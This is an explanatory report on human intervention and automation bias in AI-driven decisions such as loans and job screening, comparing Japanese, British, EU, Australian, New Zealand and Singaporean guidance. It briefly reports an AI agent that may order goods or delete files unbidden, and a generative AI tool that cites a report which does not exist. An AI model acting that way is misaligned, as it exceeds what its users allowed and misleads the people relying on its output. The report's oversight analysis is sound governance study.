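# Human intervention and automation bias in AI decisions: what national guidance asks of businesses, and whether it works

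## What human intervention and automation bias mean

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance payout. Many governments ask them to let a person step in, which is called human intervention, rather than leave such decisions to the AI alone. That person may accept whatever the system produces, in which case the intervention changes nothing. Researchers call the tendency to rely on automated output in this way automation bias. Japan's government asks businesses to address both in its AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.2, 31 March 2026).

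### One loan application

A bank might use an AI model to score loan applications. A woman applies online for $10,000. The model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance that she will default, and recommends refusal.

A person could act at four points. Before the woman applied, a credit manager decided what score counts as a pass and which applications the model may not handle. A loan officer may have to approve each recommendation before the bank sends an answer. Or the bank may send answers by default while an officer watches for any that look wrong and stops them. Finally, the woman can appeal, and someone then reopens her file.

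Some lenders have almost nobody at the middle two points. Upstart (2026), an American company that supplies AI lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported in November that over 90% of its loans were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". Upstart had used the same sentence a year earlier, so the 90% is a standing description. If it held for the third quarter, when Upstart originated 574,089 loans, more than half a million of them were fully automated. The figure leaves out people the model turned down.

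British financial firms report more caution, at least with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of AI use. Most of the agents in it recommend actions and leave the decisions to people, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. The detailed findings describe only the 105 firms they came from, not the whole sector, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). An ordinary scoring model is not an agent, so a bank could report caution about agents and still refuse loans automatically.

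### Who counts as having decided

A fully automated decision is one that takes effect without a person's real judgement on the individual case. "Real" is hard to define because most automated processes involve people somewhere. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tries to define it in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under that guidance, a credit manager who sets a bank's rules is not exercising real judgement on a case, because the system is designed before anyone applies. Nor is a clerk who only types in the data. Spot checks are not enough either, because the decisions nobody checks get no human judgement.

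Human involvement counts as meaningful when a person examines the case and has the competence, information, time and authority to change the result. Under the five criteria in the ICO's draft, the person should review the decision while the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The ICO wants this every time, before the decision reaches the person concerned. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the record and then decides to issue a warning, the involvement is meaningful, even though all the data came from the system.

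A single process can include both human and automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, then rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. Only the first candidate got a human decision, although the manager used the same software for both.

Human intervention is a looser term, and regulators define it differently. In its broad sense, it is any action by a person that can change, stop or replace an AI decision, before or after it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar definition in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), where intervening means overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*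 (2026) uses the term much more narrowly, for the review that someone can request after a fully automated decision, and calls whatever people do during the decision "involvement". The Dutch data protection regulator's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) uses "intervention" for what the ICO calls "involvement", and equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. A bank with customers in the UK and the Netherlands could therefore have an appeals desk that meets the ICO's definition of human intervention but not the Dutch regulator's, which refers to the loan officer's part in the original decision.

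Human oversight covers more than single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper separates at least three layers. At the bank, the officer would provide real-time oversight by correcting one recommendation. A developer would provide systemic oversight by noticing over several months that the model refuses more and more self-employed applicants, and retraining it. An official would provide compliance oversight by ordering that retraining because the refusals break a rule.

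Frequent interventions do not by themselves show that oversight is good. If a system needs frequent human correction to work properly, the EDPS considers its design defective and advises against deploying it until the defect is fixed.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", phrases long used in the debate about autonomous weapons. In ordinary use, a person in the loop approves each case, and a person on the loop monitors the system and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two more precisely by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without them, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the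 first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

A loan officer is in the loop if the bank sends a refusal only once the officer approves it, and on the loop if the bank sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. The two arrangements can look nearly the same on an organisation chart, but they have different results if the officer goes on holiday and nobody covers. In the first, applications pile up unanswered, while in the second, every answer goes out exactly as the model produced it.

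Many systems mix the two. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had a category of "semi-autonomous" systems, which make a range of decisions on their own but bring in people for critical or ambiguous ones. If a lender's model refers a loan application to an officer, the loan needs the officer's approval. The other applications may get no human review, so the safeguard depends on the model referring the right cases.

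People on the loop can also act at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring, periodic review after the fact, and limits that people set in advance and revise as they see how the system behaves. Only live monitoring can change the decision on a particular applicant, while the other two change how the bank treats later applicants. An appeal does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because it comes after the refusal but reopens the individual case.

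Baum and Laux argue that having a person in the loop is not necessarily safer than having one on the loop. If an officer must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking, each decision depends on their click, but they provide no oversight. A well-prepared person on the loop may protect applicants better, although that role demands sustained attention from someone who has nothing to do most of the time. Giving both roles to one person creates a conflict, because the officer must stay critical of decisions they helped produce.

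### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output when making a judgement, and Japan's guidelines describe it in similar terms. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes discounting information that contradicts the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, traces the concept to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier.

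*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias leads to. An error of commission is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, the model recommends refusing the woman's loan because it has treated one large hospital bill as a habit of overspending. The officer has seen the bill and was inclined to lend, but follows the recommendation and refuses. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, another applicant sends in a forged payslip, the system gives no warning, and an officer who would normally have checked the payslip approves the loan without opening it.

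An officer who accepts a wrong output is not always showing automation bias, since they might have misjudged the application without it. One measure of the bias, which *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, therefore counts only the cases in which a person first reached the right answer and then switched to the system's wrong one. This isolates errors of commission well but cannot detect omissions, where there was no advice to switch to. An officer may also see that the output is wrong and let it stand for fear of the consequences of overriding it, a problem that the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses separately. Training about automation bias would not help that officer, who judged the output correctly but lacks the authority to override it, or feels that they do.

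The same EDPS paper says that when automation bias leads an operator to accept an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect automated, even if a person signs the letter. So a bank can start with meaningful human involvement and gradually lose it as its officers come to trust the model, even if its written procedures stay the same.

Automation bias is a bias in the human reviewer, but it gets confused with bias in the AI's own output. A model that scores applicants from one district lower than equally reliable applicants from another is biased even if no human ever sees the scores. Either bias can exist without the other, but they do harm together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a hiring algorithm biased against minorities, where the reviewer who was meant to catch the unfairness passes it on or makes it worse.

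The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is right. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* places it and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, treats both as core problems for the safe use of AI. A business wants reviewers to trust a system only as much as its reliability warrants. Warning them against automation bias could leave them distrusting good advice.

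### When review makes decisions worse

An invented example shows why overshooting matters. The bank's model makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 100 wrong. An officer reviews them all, corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong. The officer fixes 40 errors, leaving 60, but adds 45 by changing 5% of the 900 right decisions. The bank now has 105 errors, five more than before it paid for the reviews.

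To put this generally, let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is e × (1 − d) + f × (1 − e). Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than e, which comes down to:

d × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the condition narrowly fails. The officer would break even if they caught 45% of the errors, or spoiled only about 4.4% of the right decisions.

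The same officer, with the same d and f, would do useful work on a worse model and serious damage on a better one:

| AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the officer misses | Right decisions the officer spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 61 |

In practice, d and f would probably change. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The officer may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. But an officer who defers more will also spoil fewer correct decisions, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

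Complete deference makes both d and f zero. The total stays at 100 errors, so automation bias on its own cannot push it above what the AI would have produced unaided. Automation bias removes the benefit of review, while any errors that review adds come from wrongly overruling the AI, through algorithm aversion or misjudgement. Compared with an officer working without AI, however, automation bias can increase errors, because the officer gives up answers that would have been right.

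The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, shows very little of this. The officer in the example overrode 85 decisions out of 1,000, of which 40 were improvements. A second officer might also override 85, but fix 70 errors and make 15 correct decisions wrong, leaving 45 errors in total. An auditor who saw only the 8.5% override rate could not tell the two officers apart. The first officer might meet all five of the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement but would fail the definition in the EDPS's 2025 paper, under which meaningful oversight improves the quality of the decisions.

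The formula treats all errors as equally costly, which is rarely true in lending. Approving someone who defaults may lose the bank most of the $10,000, while refusing someone who would have repaid loses the bank some interest and may cost the applicant much more. If most of the 40 errors the officer fixed were costly and most of the 45 new ones were not, the review was worth having even though it increased the number of errors.

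*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a related rule that includes costs. Let q be the probability that an output is right, r the probability of error after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Review has the lower expected loss only if q < 1 − r − c/L. For the first officer, q is 0.9 and r is 0.105, so the right-hand side is at most 0.895, and review would increase the expected loss even if it were free. For the second officer, r is 0.045, so review lowers the expected loss if it costs less than 5.5% of the loss from an error, or $110 for a $2,000 error.

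L and r differ between kinds of decision, so no single confidence threshold for sending cases to a person will suit them all. To use the rule, a bank would need to estimate r, which means finding out how often its reviewers are wrong.

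## What Japan's AI Guidelines for Business ask

*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, covers human intervention and automation bias together in two sentences under the heading "Fairness". Under the guidelines, businesses should consider timely human intervention instead of letting AI decide alone. If they involve a person, it is essential that they keep automation bias from influencing that person's judgement. The Japanese wording is less demanding than the English translation.

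### Whom the guidelines address, and with what force

The ministries divide businesses into three roles. AI developers build models and systems, AI providers turn them into products and services, and AI business users (often called deployers elsewhere) use them in their work. Public bodies count as businesses, and one organisation can hold several roles. The bank in the earlier loan example would be a business user if it bought its scoring model, and would hold all three roles if it built its own. The guidelines are not directed at the woman who applied for the loan, but they ask the bank to try to protect people like her from unexpected disadvantages.

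The guidelines are not binding. The ministries say they chose "soft law" because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might hold back innovation. They ask each business to match its precautions to the severity and likelihood of harm, and warn that too many precautions could reduce the benefits of AI. The guidelines set no penalty for a company that ignores them, although the ministries point out that it may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate. Existing laws, such as the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, still apply.

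Japan also has a statute on AI, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (AI Act), which came fully into force in September 2025. According to *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), by the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and in substance only Article 7 is directed at businesses. Article 13 provides for a further guideline, which the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. This guideline encourages voluntary efforts by everyone who researches, develops or uses AI.

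The December guideline therefore has a basis in statute, while the business guidelines predate the Act, having first appeared in April 2024. The ministries added references to both the Act and the December guideline in Version 1.2, as their marked-up English text shows. One Asia Lawyers Group describes the two sets of guidelines as filling gaps in the Act, and warns companies not to assume that they have nothing to do because the law is limited. This arrangement may not last, since the Cabinet adopted a plan in July 2026 that commits the government to constant review of its AI rules, including the Act.

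### Two sentences under "Fairness"

The ministries ask businesses to "consider implementing timely human interventions, rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". Because they ask businesses only to "consider" this, a company would have done what they ask even if it concluded that having a person review its AI's decisions would cost more than it was worth, and left the AI to decide.

Leaving businesses this choice is defensible because review can make a good model worse, as in the loan calculation, and a flat rule would require review even then. But a company can also skip review where applicants badly need it. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the company does not have to show a regulator that it considered whether review was needed.

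The guidelines do not define "timely". Neither it nor "human intervention" is in their opening list of terms, which includes "inference" and "AI agent". For a loan, a timely intervention could come before the bank sends the refusal, or soon enough afterwards for the applicant to still buy the car she wanted. The deadline depends on how the decision affects the person and how easily it can be undone, and the ministries leave each business to work that out.

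The purpose of the intervention is "to prevent AI from generating unfair results". If that is taken literally, a person who looks at an output after the AI has produced it is too late, and can only stop it from taking effect. The word "unfair" is a more important limit, because under this heading the ministries are concerned with unjust bias and discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, age and religion. A model that misreads hospital bills for all applicants alike makes bad decisions without obviously discriminating against anyone, so this passage gives a weaker reason for having a person intervene. The ministries give wider reasons in the part for business users, where they write that human intervention preserves dignity and autonomy and helps prevent unexpected incidents.

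People can also introduce unfairness. The ministries list the behaviour of business users as a possible source of bias, under the same heading where they recommend human intervention. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from one district would therefore count as a fairness problem.

The sentence about automation bias uses stronger language, but it covers only measures taken "during this process", meaning the process in which a person intervenes. It therefore does not apply to a company that leaves everything to its AI, which has no reviewer to protect from the bias. If a company does appoint a reviewer, its measures should prevent the bias from influencing human judgement, and reducing the influence would not be enough.

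### What the Japanese wording changes

The English version is a provisional translation, and its cover refers readers to the Japanese for accuracy. The two sentences have identical wording in the Japanese text of Version 1.1 and in the Japanese draft of Version 1.2. A literal rendering differs from the official English in several places:

| Official English | Literal rendering of the Japanese |
|---|---|
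| "rather than letting AI make the decisions alone" | "not only having AI judge alone" |
| "timely human interventions" | "uses that bring in human judgement at an appropriate time" |
| "It is essential to implement measures" | "should take measures" |

The English version has "rather than" where the Japanese has "not only", and this difference matters most. An English reader could take the sentence as advice against full automation. In the Japanese version, a business may still let the AI judge alone but should consider adding human judgement.

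"At an appropriate time" is also broader than "timely", which sounds prompt. It might include a time before the model runs, when someone decides which applications it may handle. The Japanese also makes clear that the business considers a way of using AI. That suggests a decision about how to arrange the work, which a manager could make once, rather than a decision about each applicant.

The Japanese wording is stricter than the English in one respect, because it refers to human judgement, whereas "intervention" could cover pressing a stop button. An officer who approves every refusal without reading it has intervened in a sense, but has hardly exercised judgement. The Japanese wording is therefore closer to what the UK's ICO calls meaningful involvement, although it lacks the ICO's detailed criteria.

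"Should" is only slightly weaker than "essential". The ministries use the same Japanese verb form when they tell businesses to obey existing laws, so it is among the firmer expressions in the document. In both Japanese and English, the guidelines use a stronger verb for the measures against automation bias than for human intervention itself.

Elsewhere the translation is confusing. The phrase "positively process these activities with limited resources" translates Japanese that means businesses should proceed voluntarily, taking account of each business's limited resources. The Japanese supports a small company's case for a lighter form of review more clearly than the English does.

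### Dependence on AI, control, and decisions about people

Other parts of the guidelines address the same problem in firmer terms. Under "Human-centric", the ministries ask all businesses to watch for the risk of heavy dependence on AI and to take the necessary countermeasures. They give automation bias as an example, although the translation says "automated biases", which an English reader could mistake for bias in the AI's output. The request applies whether or not a company has decided to use a reviewer, so it would cover a sales team that relies on an AI's forecasts even if nobody formally approves them.

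One footnote defines automation bias, and another reports two proposed remedies. The first is training in the characteristics and limits of AI, so that people do not accept its outputs uncritically. In the Japanese text, this training should also cover the AI's shortcomings. The second is that people should independently work out the grounds for approving an AI's judgement before they approve it. Whether either remedy works has to be tested by experiment.

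The second remedy doesn't specify whether the person should review the case before seeing the model's recommendation. One loan officer might read the file and write down a view before opening the recommendation. Another might read the recommendation first and then search the file for reasons to agree with it. Both have thought about the grounds before approving, but the second officer's reasons are much less independent. The remedy applies when a person is approving something, so it can catch a wrong refusal that reaches the officer, but it does little about a forged payslip in an application that the system never sent to the officer.

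Under "Safety", the ministries ask businesses to ensure that people can control an AI system as necessary, including through periodic and objective monitoring. How much control is necessary depends on the system's nature and purpose, and on the severity and likelihood of any violation of people's rights. These factors can help a business decide where to place its reviewers. A system that can wrongly deny someone a job calls for more human control than one that sorts office mail. But a company could meet this request by checking its system every month and keeping the means to switch it off, without anyone reviewing decisions before they take effect.

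The same part of the guidelines mentions human intervention in the use of generative AI, because polished outputs can mislead people or infringe someone's intellectual property. To help, it suggests better user interfaces and watermarks that identify AI-generated material. A watermark can alert people to material that may need judging, but they still have to judge it themselves.

The most concrete request is for business users, and it applies when a company intends to use an AI's output as a reference in evaluating a particular person or group. The two ministries ask the company to:

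- notify the people it is evaluating that it uses AI;
- follow the recommended procedures for accuracy, fairness and transparency;
- have people make a reasonable judgement that takes automation bias into account;
- give an explanation if someone it has evaluated asks for one.

This request omits the word "consider". A company that evaluates people with AI should have a person make a judgement. The bank with its loan applicants seems to fall under both this request and the general one.

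The phrase "as a reference" raises a difficulty because it implies a decision-maker who consults the AI's output. If a company lets its AI reject people outright, the output is the decision, and a literal-minded lawyer might argue that the request no longer applies. A company that automated more would then owe people less, which would be perverse. The ministries probably assumed that a person would make the evaluation. Still, the main text never states that AI alone must not decide about people, and the general passage asks companies only to consider the alternative.

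### From 2019 to Version 1.2

The idea of human intervention is older than the current guidelines. In August 2019 the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert body under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, published a detailed explanation of its AI utilization principles. The first principle is proper use, which includes a suitable division of roles between people and AI systems. Under it, the explanation lists the intervention of human judgement as an issue, using the same Japanese phrase that now heads the passage under "Fairness". There it was part of a broad question about which work people should do and which they should leave to machines.

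Susumu Hirano of Chuo University took examples of countermeasures from that document before Version 1.1 appeared, for an article on automation bias in the machine screening of job applicants. The article also draws examples from the EU's draft AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In it, Hirano replies to writers who think that algorithm aversion is the greater danger, and that society loses out when people insist on human decisions even though the AI is more accurate. The two sentences in the guidelines warn reviewers about trusting AI too much but not about trusting it too little.

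In April 2024 the two ministries merged the 2019 utilization guidelines with two other documents to make the AI Guidelines for Business. A minor revision, Version 1.01 (2024), followed in November, and Version 1.1 in March 2025. Version 1.1 already contained the two sentences on intervention and automation bias, as well as the footnotes with the definition and the remedies. In the latest revision, Version 1.2, the ministries changed some of the surrounding text. For instance, they added algorithms to a list of possible sources of bias and removed a mention of unconscious bias from an item just below.

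The larger changes in Version 1.2 concern AI agents and physical AI, meaning AI that acts through machines such as robots and cars. According to slides the ministries prepared in March 2026, their expert advisers thought that both technologies were spreading and bringing new risks, and that the guidelines should spell out what each kind of business has to deal with. The advisers also worried that the document was getting long for small firms and local governments new to the subject. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that the ministries have since been considering a handbook and a chatbot to help people use the guidelines.

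Version 1.2 adds definitions of two kinds of system. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a specific goal, and physical AI acts "without human intervention". The second definition seems to conflict with the guidelines' existing request that businesses consider human intervention, but the two can be reconciled. A warehouse robot cannot wait for approval at every turn, yet a manager can still decide where it may drive, watch how it performs and stop it. The ministries describe this kind of control under "Safety", and it differs from judging individual decisions.

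The ministries' Japanese appendix to Version 1.2 (2026) gives more detail on what agents do. In one example, an airline's agent suggests a destination, checks for seats and completes the booking. In another, an agent looks after a company's sales leads around the clock, arranging meetings and sending personalised emails. The appendix warns that an agent may order goods or delete files when nobody meant it to. For the airline's agent, an appropriate time for human judgement is presumably just before the booking becomes final, since cancelling may cost money. The sales agent has no such obvious moment, because it takes many small actions and few seem worth stopping for.

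The guidelines recommend human intervention, but in an appendix footnote the ministries acknowledge that, as agents become more autonomous, human monitoring alone may be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems. They suggest looking into other safeguards, such as having AI systems monitor one another. However, a person who relies on one AI to report another's failures could show automation bias towards the AI that does the reporting.

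The main text covers what businesses should do and why, and the appendix covers how to do it, according to the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026). The appendix has a separate part for business users, with specific methods under each item, and a checklist and worksheet that exist only in Japanese. The outline names "excessive dependence" as one of the example risks. None of the methods is compulsory. The ministries expect each company to drop the worksheet items it does not need, put someone in charge and set a date for reviewing its answers. They also advise companies to consider whether a precaution is practicable and to use limited resources where they do most good. A company can use the worksheet to turn "an appropriate time" into a rule for its staff, but it has to write that rule itself.

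### A company that ranks job applicants

The first example of an AI system in the ministries' appendix is a hiring tool. A corporate group trains a model on past application forms and records of who received an offer. Its recruiters use the model's output as reference information when they screen new applications. The group holds all three roles of developer, provider and user, and the applicants are the people the system affects.

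Suppose that such a company receives 600 applications for 30 interviews. Its AI ranks all 600. A recruiter reads the top 30 files, finds nothing wrong and invites those applicants. The other 570 get a polite refusal by email. The guidelines settle some of what the company should do and leave the rest to its own judgement:

| Matter | What the guidelines settle | What they leave to the company |
|---|---|---|
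| Notice | Applicants should learn that the company uses AI to evaluate them | How much detail to give, and when |
| Human judgement | People should make a reasonable judgement, allowing for automation bias | Who judges, for how long, and which files they read |
| Training | Staff who work with the AI should understand it well enough for their role | What the training contains, and whether anyone tests its effect |
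| Explanation | An applicant who asks should get one | What it contains, and whether anyone looks at the application again |

The hardest question is whether a person has judged the other 570 applicants. The recruiter exercised judgement on only 30 files, and the remaining applicants lost their chance because of their rank. By the standard of the ICO's hiring example, they did not get a human decision. The Japanese guidelines have no example that settles the matter. The company could say that its recruiter judged the ranking as a whole, but an applicant in 412th place could fairly reply that the company was evaluating a particular individual, whom no person had judged.

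Reading every file would answer the objection, but at five minutes each, the 570 files would take 47.5 hours, more than a working week for one recruiter. The company might instead read a random 60 of them, which would take five hours and leave 510 applicants without a human reader. The ministries want precautions to match the risk, so a company could defend the sample more easily for a summer job than for a career post, though the ministries give no figure for either.

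It also matters when the recruiter sees the ranking. Someone who opens a file marked "412th" will probably read it differently from someone who has not seen the rank. The footnote's remedy, independent thought before approval, would work best if the software hid the rank until the recruiter had noted a view, and only the supplier may be able to arrange that. The ministries ask AI providers to examine whether a user interface could arbitrarily restrict the decisions of business users. A screen that displays the top 30 and has no button for opening the rest would probably count as such a restriction.

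Even a careful recruiter could miss the unfairness that the passage is meant to prevent. If 300 of the applicants are women and 300 are men, and the top 30 consists of 6 women and 24 men, the AI has put forward 2% of the women and 8% of the men. The recruiter reads 30 files from well-qualified people and finds nothing wrong with any of them, because the disparity is visible only when someone counts the men and women. The disparity might have an innocent explanation, but nobody will look for one until someone notices the difference.

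In one such case, described in the appendix, an IT company built a recruitment AI and found that it discriminated against women, reportedly because most of the applicants in ten years of training data had been men. The company tried to correct the system, then abandoned it for fear that it would discriminate in some other way. Reading individual files more attentively would have been a poor way to find such a fault. In the item that follows the two sentences, the ministries ask businesses to set up a clear and transparent process for analysing whether bias has arisen. A recruiter trained to resist automation bias can read applications well without ever comparing results across groups, so the ranking company needs someone to do that as well.

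If the applicant in 412th place writes to ask what happened, the company should explain, though it need not disclose its algorithm or source code. The ministries also suggest a help desk for such enquiries. They consider it desirable to respond appropriately to people whom an AI's evaluation has put at a disadvantage, and they ask companies to have a policy for cases that harm people's interests. The main text does not give the applicant a right to a new decision by a person. If the recruiter opens the file for the first time to write the explanation and finds a strong candidate, the company has to decide for itself whether to offer a thirty-first interview.

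## Voluntary guidance in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States

Japan's ministries leave each company to decide when a person should judge a case and what that person needs to judge it well. Government bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States have also written voluntary guidance for businesses, and some answer these questions more fully. The authorities in New Zealand and Singapore define automation bias, while Australia's current guidance does not use the term.

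### Australia: review for high-stakes decisions

Australia's main text for businesses is the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which has two versions. The short one is for organisations new to AI, and the long one is for governance professionals and technical experts. Both set out the same six practices, and the sixth is "Maintain human control".

In the short version, the Centre asks businesses to match human oversight to the system's autonomy and to the stakes. It suggests this could mean automated monitoring for low-stakes uses and "mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions". Despite the word "mandatory", nobody enforces this, because the guidance is voluntary and the Centre offers the arrangement only as a possibility. The suggestion is still closer than the Japanese text to a recommendation that a person at a bank review loan refusals.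 The Centre gives lending and the ranking of job applicants as examples of uses that can do far more harm than software for reordering stock. In the long version, the practice on human control does not mention mandatory review, and the Centre asks only that a person "appropriately oversees" any AI system in use.

The Centre also asks for points at which people can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system. A loan officer can override the model to change a single refusal. But if an update makes the model refuse self-employed applicants, the bank needs to roll back to the earlier version, which would work better than overriding refusals one at a time.

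In the long version of its guidance, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks businesses to define the competencies and authority of each accountable person and to give them the necessary resources. It also says that anyone who oversees or uses the system should learn what it can do, how it fails and when to intervene. The short version lists this training under "next steps" and oversight and override points under "getting started". A small firm that followed this order could have a reviewer in place for some time before teaching them how the system fails.

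The guidance updates the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024. The Centre condensed ten "guardrails" into six practices, removed language it considered redundant and added advice for developers. The earlier text, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, asked businesses to give the accountable person "sufficient authority to oversee, intervene and be effective". The Centre's conversion table matches that request to new ones to name accountable people and define their authority, but a bank can define an officer's authority clearly and still give the officer too little. The new guidance is firmer on when to use a reviewer. The 2024 text said only that high-impact decisions "may warrant direct human oversight".

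In the 2024 standard, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also warned of a problem close to automation bias. It called users' over-reliance on AI outputs a key risk and asked businesses to keep addressing it, because the risk may change as people become familiar with a system. This warning was in an explanatory note, and the conversion table covers only the numbered actions. The Centre left the warning out of the long version. The short version mentions over-reliance twice, once as a possible effect on people and once as something that a clear account of the system's limits can prevent. Neither mention is under "Maintain human control", so a business could complete that practice without checking whether its reviewer simply agrees with the AI.

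The National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Australian privacy law will add transparency duties for some automated decisions from 10 December 2026, but these cover what a business discloses, so a bank could meet them without having anyone review a refusal.

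### New Zealand: a person in every big decision

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) writes in its *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* (2025) that when AI helps to make big decisions, such as those about money, health or the law, "a person should always be involved". A system that suggests films may not need a person to check it. The decision on the $10,000 loan is about money, so on a plain reading the bank should involve someone.

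The ministry then interprets "involved" broadly. A person may make every final decision after seeing the AI's output, or may review only results that are especially risky or in which the AI has low confidence. The ministry's example is fraud detection, where the AI scans transactions and an analyst decides about those it flags. If the bank handled loans this way, its officer would see the applications on which the model had low confidence. The officer would never see a wrong refusal that the model made with high confidence, although the bank could still say that a person was involved in its lending.

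The ministry says the right amount of review usually depends on how reliable the system has been and how much inaccuracy the business can tolerate. The second factor is a problem for the applicant, who may have more to lose from a wrong refusal than the bank does.

MBIE is clearer about automation bias, and warns that it can stop a person from acting as an independent check. It says reviewers should therefore understand the bias, look for other biases of their own and know the subject well enough to recognise inaccuracies. It does not mention the authority reviewers need to overrule the system, or the time they need. An Australian bank could follow its national guidance by giving an officer defined authority without teaching them about automation bias. In a New Zealand bank that followed MBIE's guidance, an officer might understand the bias but still be afraid to overrule the system.

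The ministry also suggests changing the system to split a task into intermediate outputs that people can check. For a loan, the software could first show the income it had read from the payslips, then the regular spending it had found in the bank statements, and finally the score. At the second step, an officer would have a fair chance of noticing that the model had counted a single hospital bill as regular spending. An officer who sees only "refuse" can check nothing except the conclusion. The ministry also suggests displaying a confidence percentage. This could help reviewers, but they may also look less carefully at an output marked 95%.

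Small details of software design also affect whether people review AI output. The ministry points out that people are less likely to check an AI-written email if the software puts it in the email window and they only have to click "send". The same would apply to a refusal letter that was ready to send when the officer opened the file.

One of the ministry's invented scenarios illustrates automation bias, although the ministry does not use the term there. A consultant asks a generative AI tool to summarise research, reviews the result lightly and passes it to a client. The client looks up a striking statistic and finds that the report it supposedly came from does not exist. The firm then requires someone who knows the subject to review every AI output, and staff must check each citation against its original source. The citation rule is useful because it tells reviewers to find the source document,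 whereas they could "review" a paragraph just by reading it.

### Singapore: probability and severity of harm

In 2020, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) and Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which offers a method for choosing how much human involvement a decision needs. Chambers and Partners' law guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the framework among the country's voluntary guidelines.

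A business chooses between three approaches: a human in the loop, a human over the loop (the supervising role others call "on the loop") and a human out of the loop, where nobody can override the AI's decisions.

To choose, the business first decides what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs that against the risks. It then rates the probability and severity of the harm a decision could do to someone, each as high or low, in a four-cell matrix. PDPC adds that other factors may matter, including whether the harm is reversible, the person has recourse and human involvement is feasible. The business should review its choice regularly.

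In PDPC's example of a low-harm case, an online shop wants to recommend food products automatically to save effort. The harm is a recommendation that does not suit the customer, and its severity is low because the customer still decides what to buy. The probability could be high or low, depending on how good the system is. PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human intervention. The answer would be the same if 300 of every 1,000 recommendations were useless.

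The loan calls for a different approach. Suppose the model gets 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, a third of the shop's rate. A wrong refusal may leave the woman without a car she needs for work, so the bank should grade the severity as high. The harm is partly reversible because she can appeal or apply elsewhere, but she may not know that the model misread her file. Review is feasible, since loan officers read applications anyway. These factors point to a human in the loop, with an officer approving each refusal before it goes out. PDPC says this approach also requires the AI to supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights.

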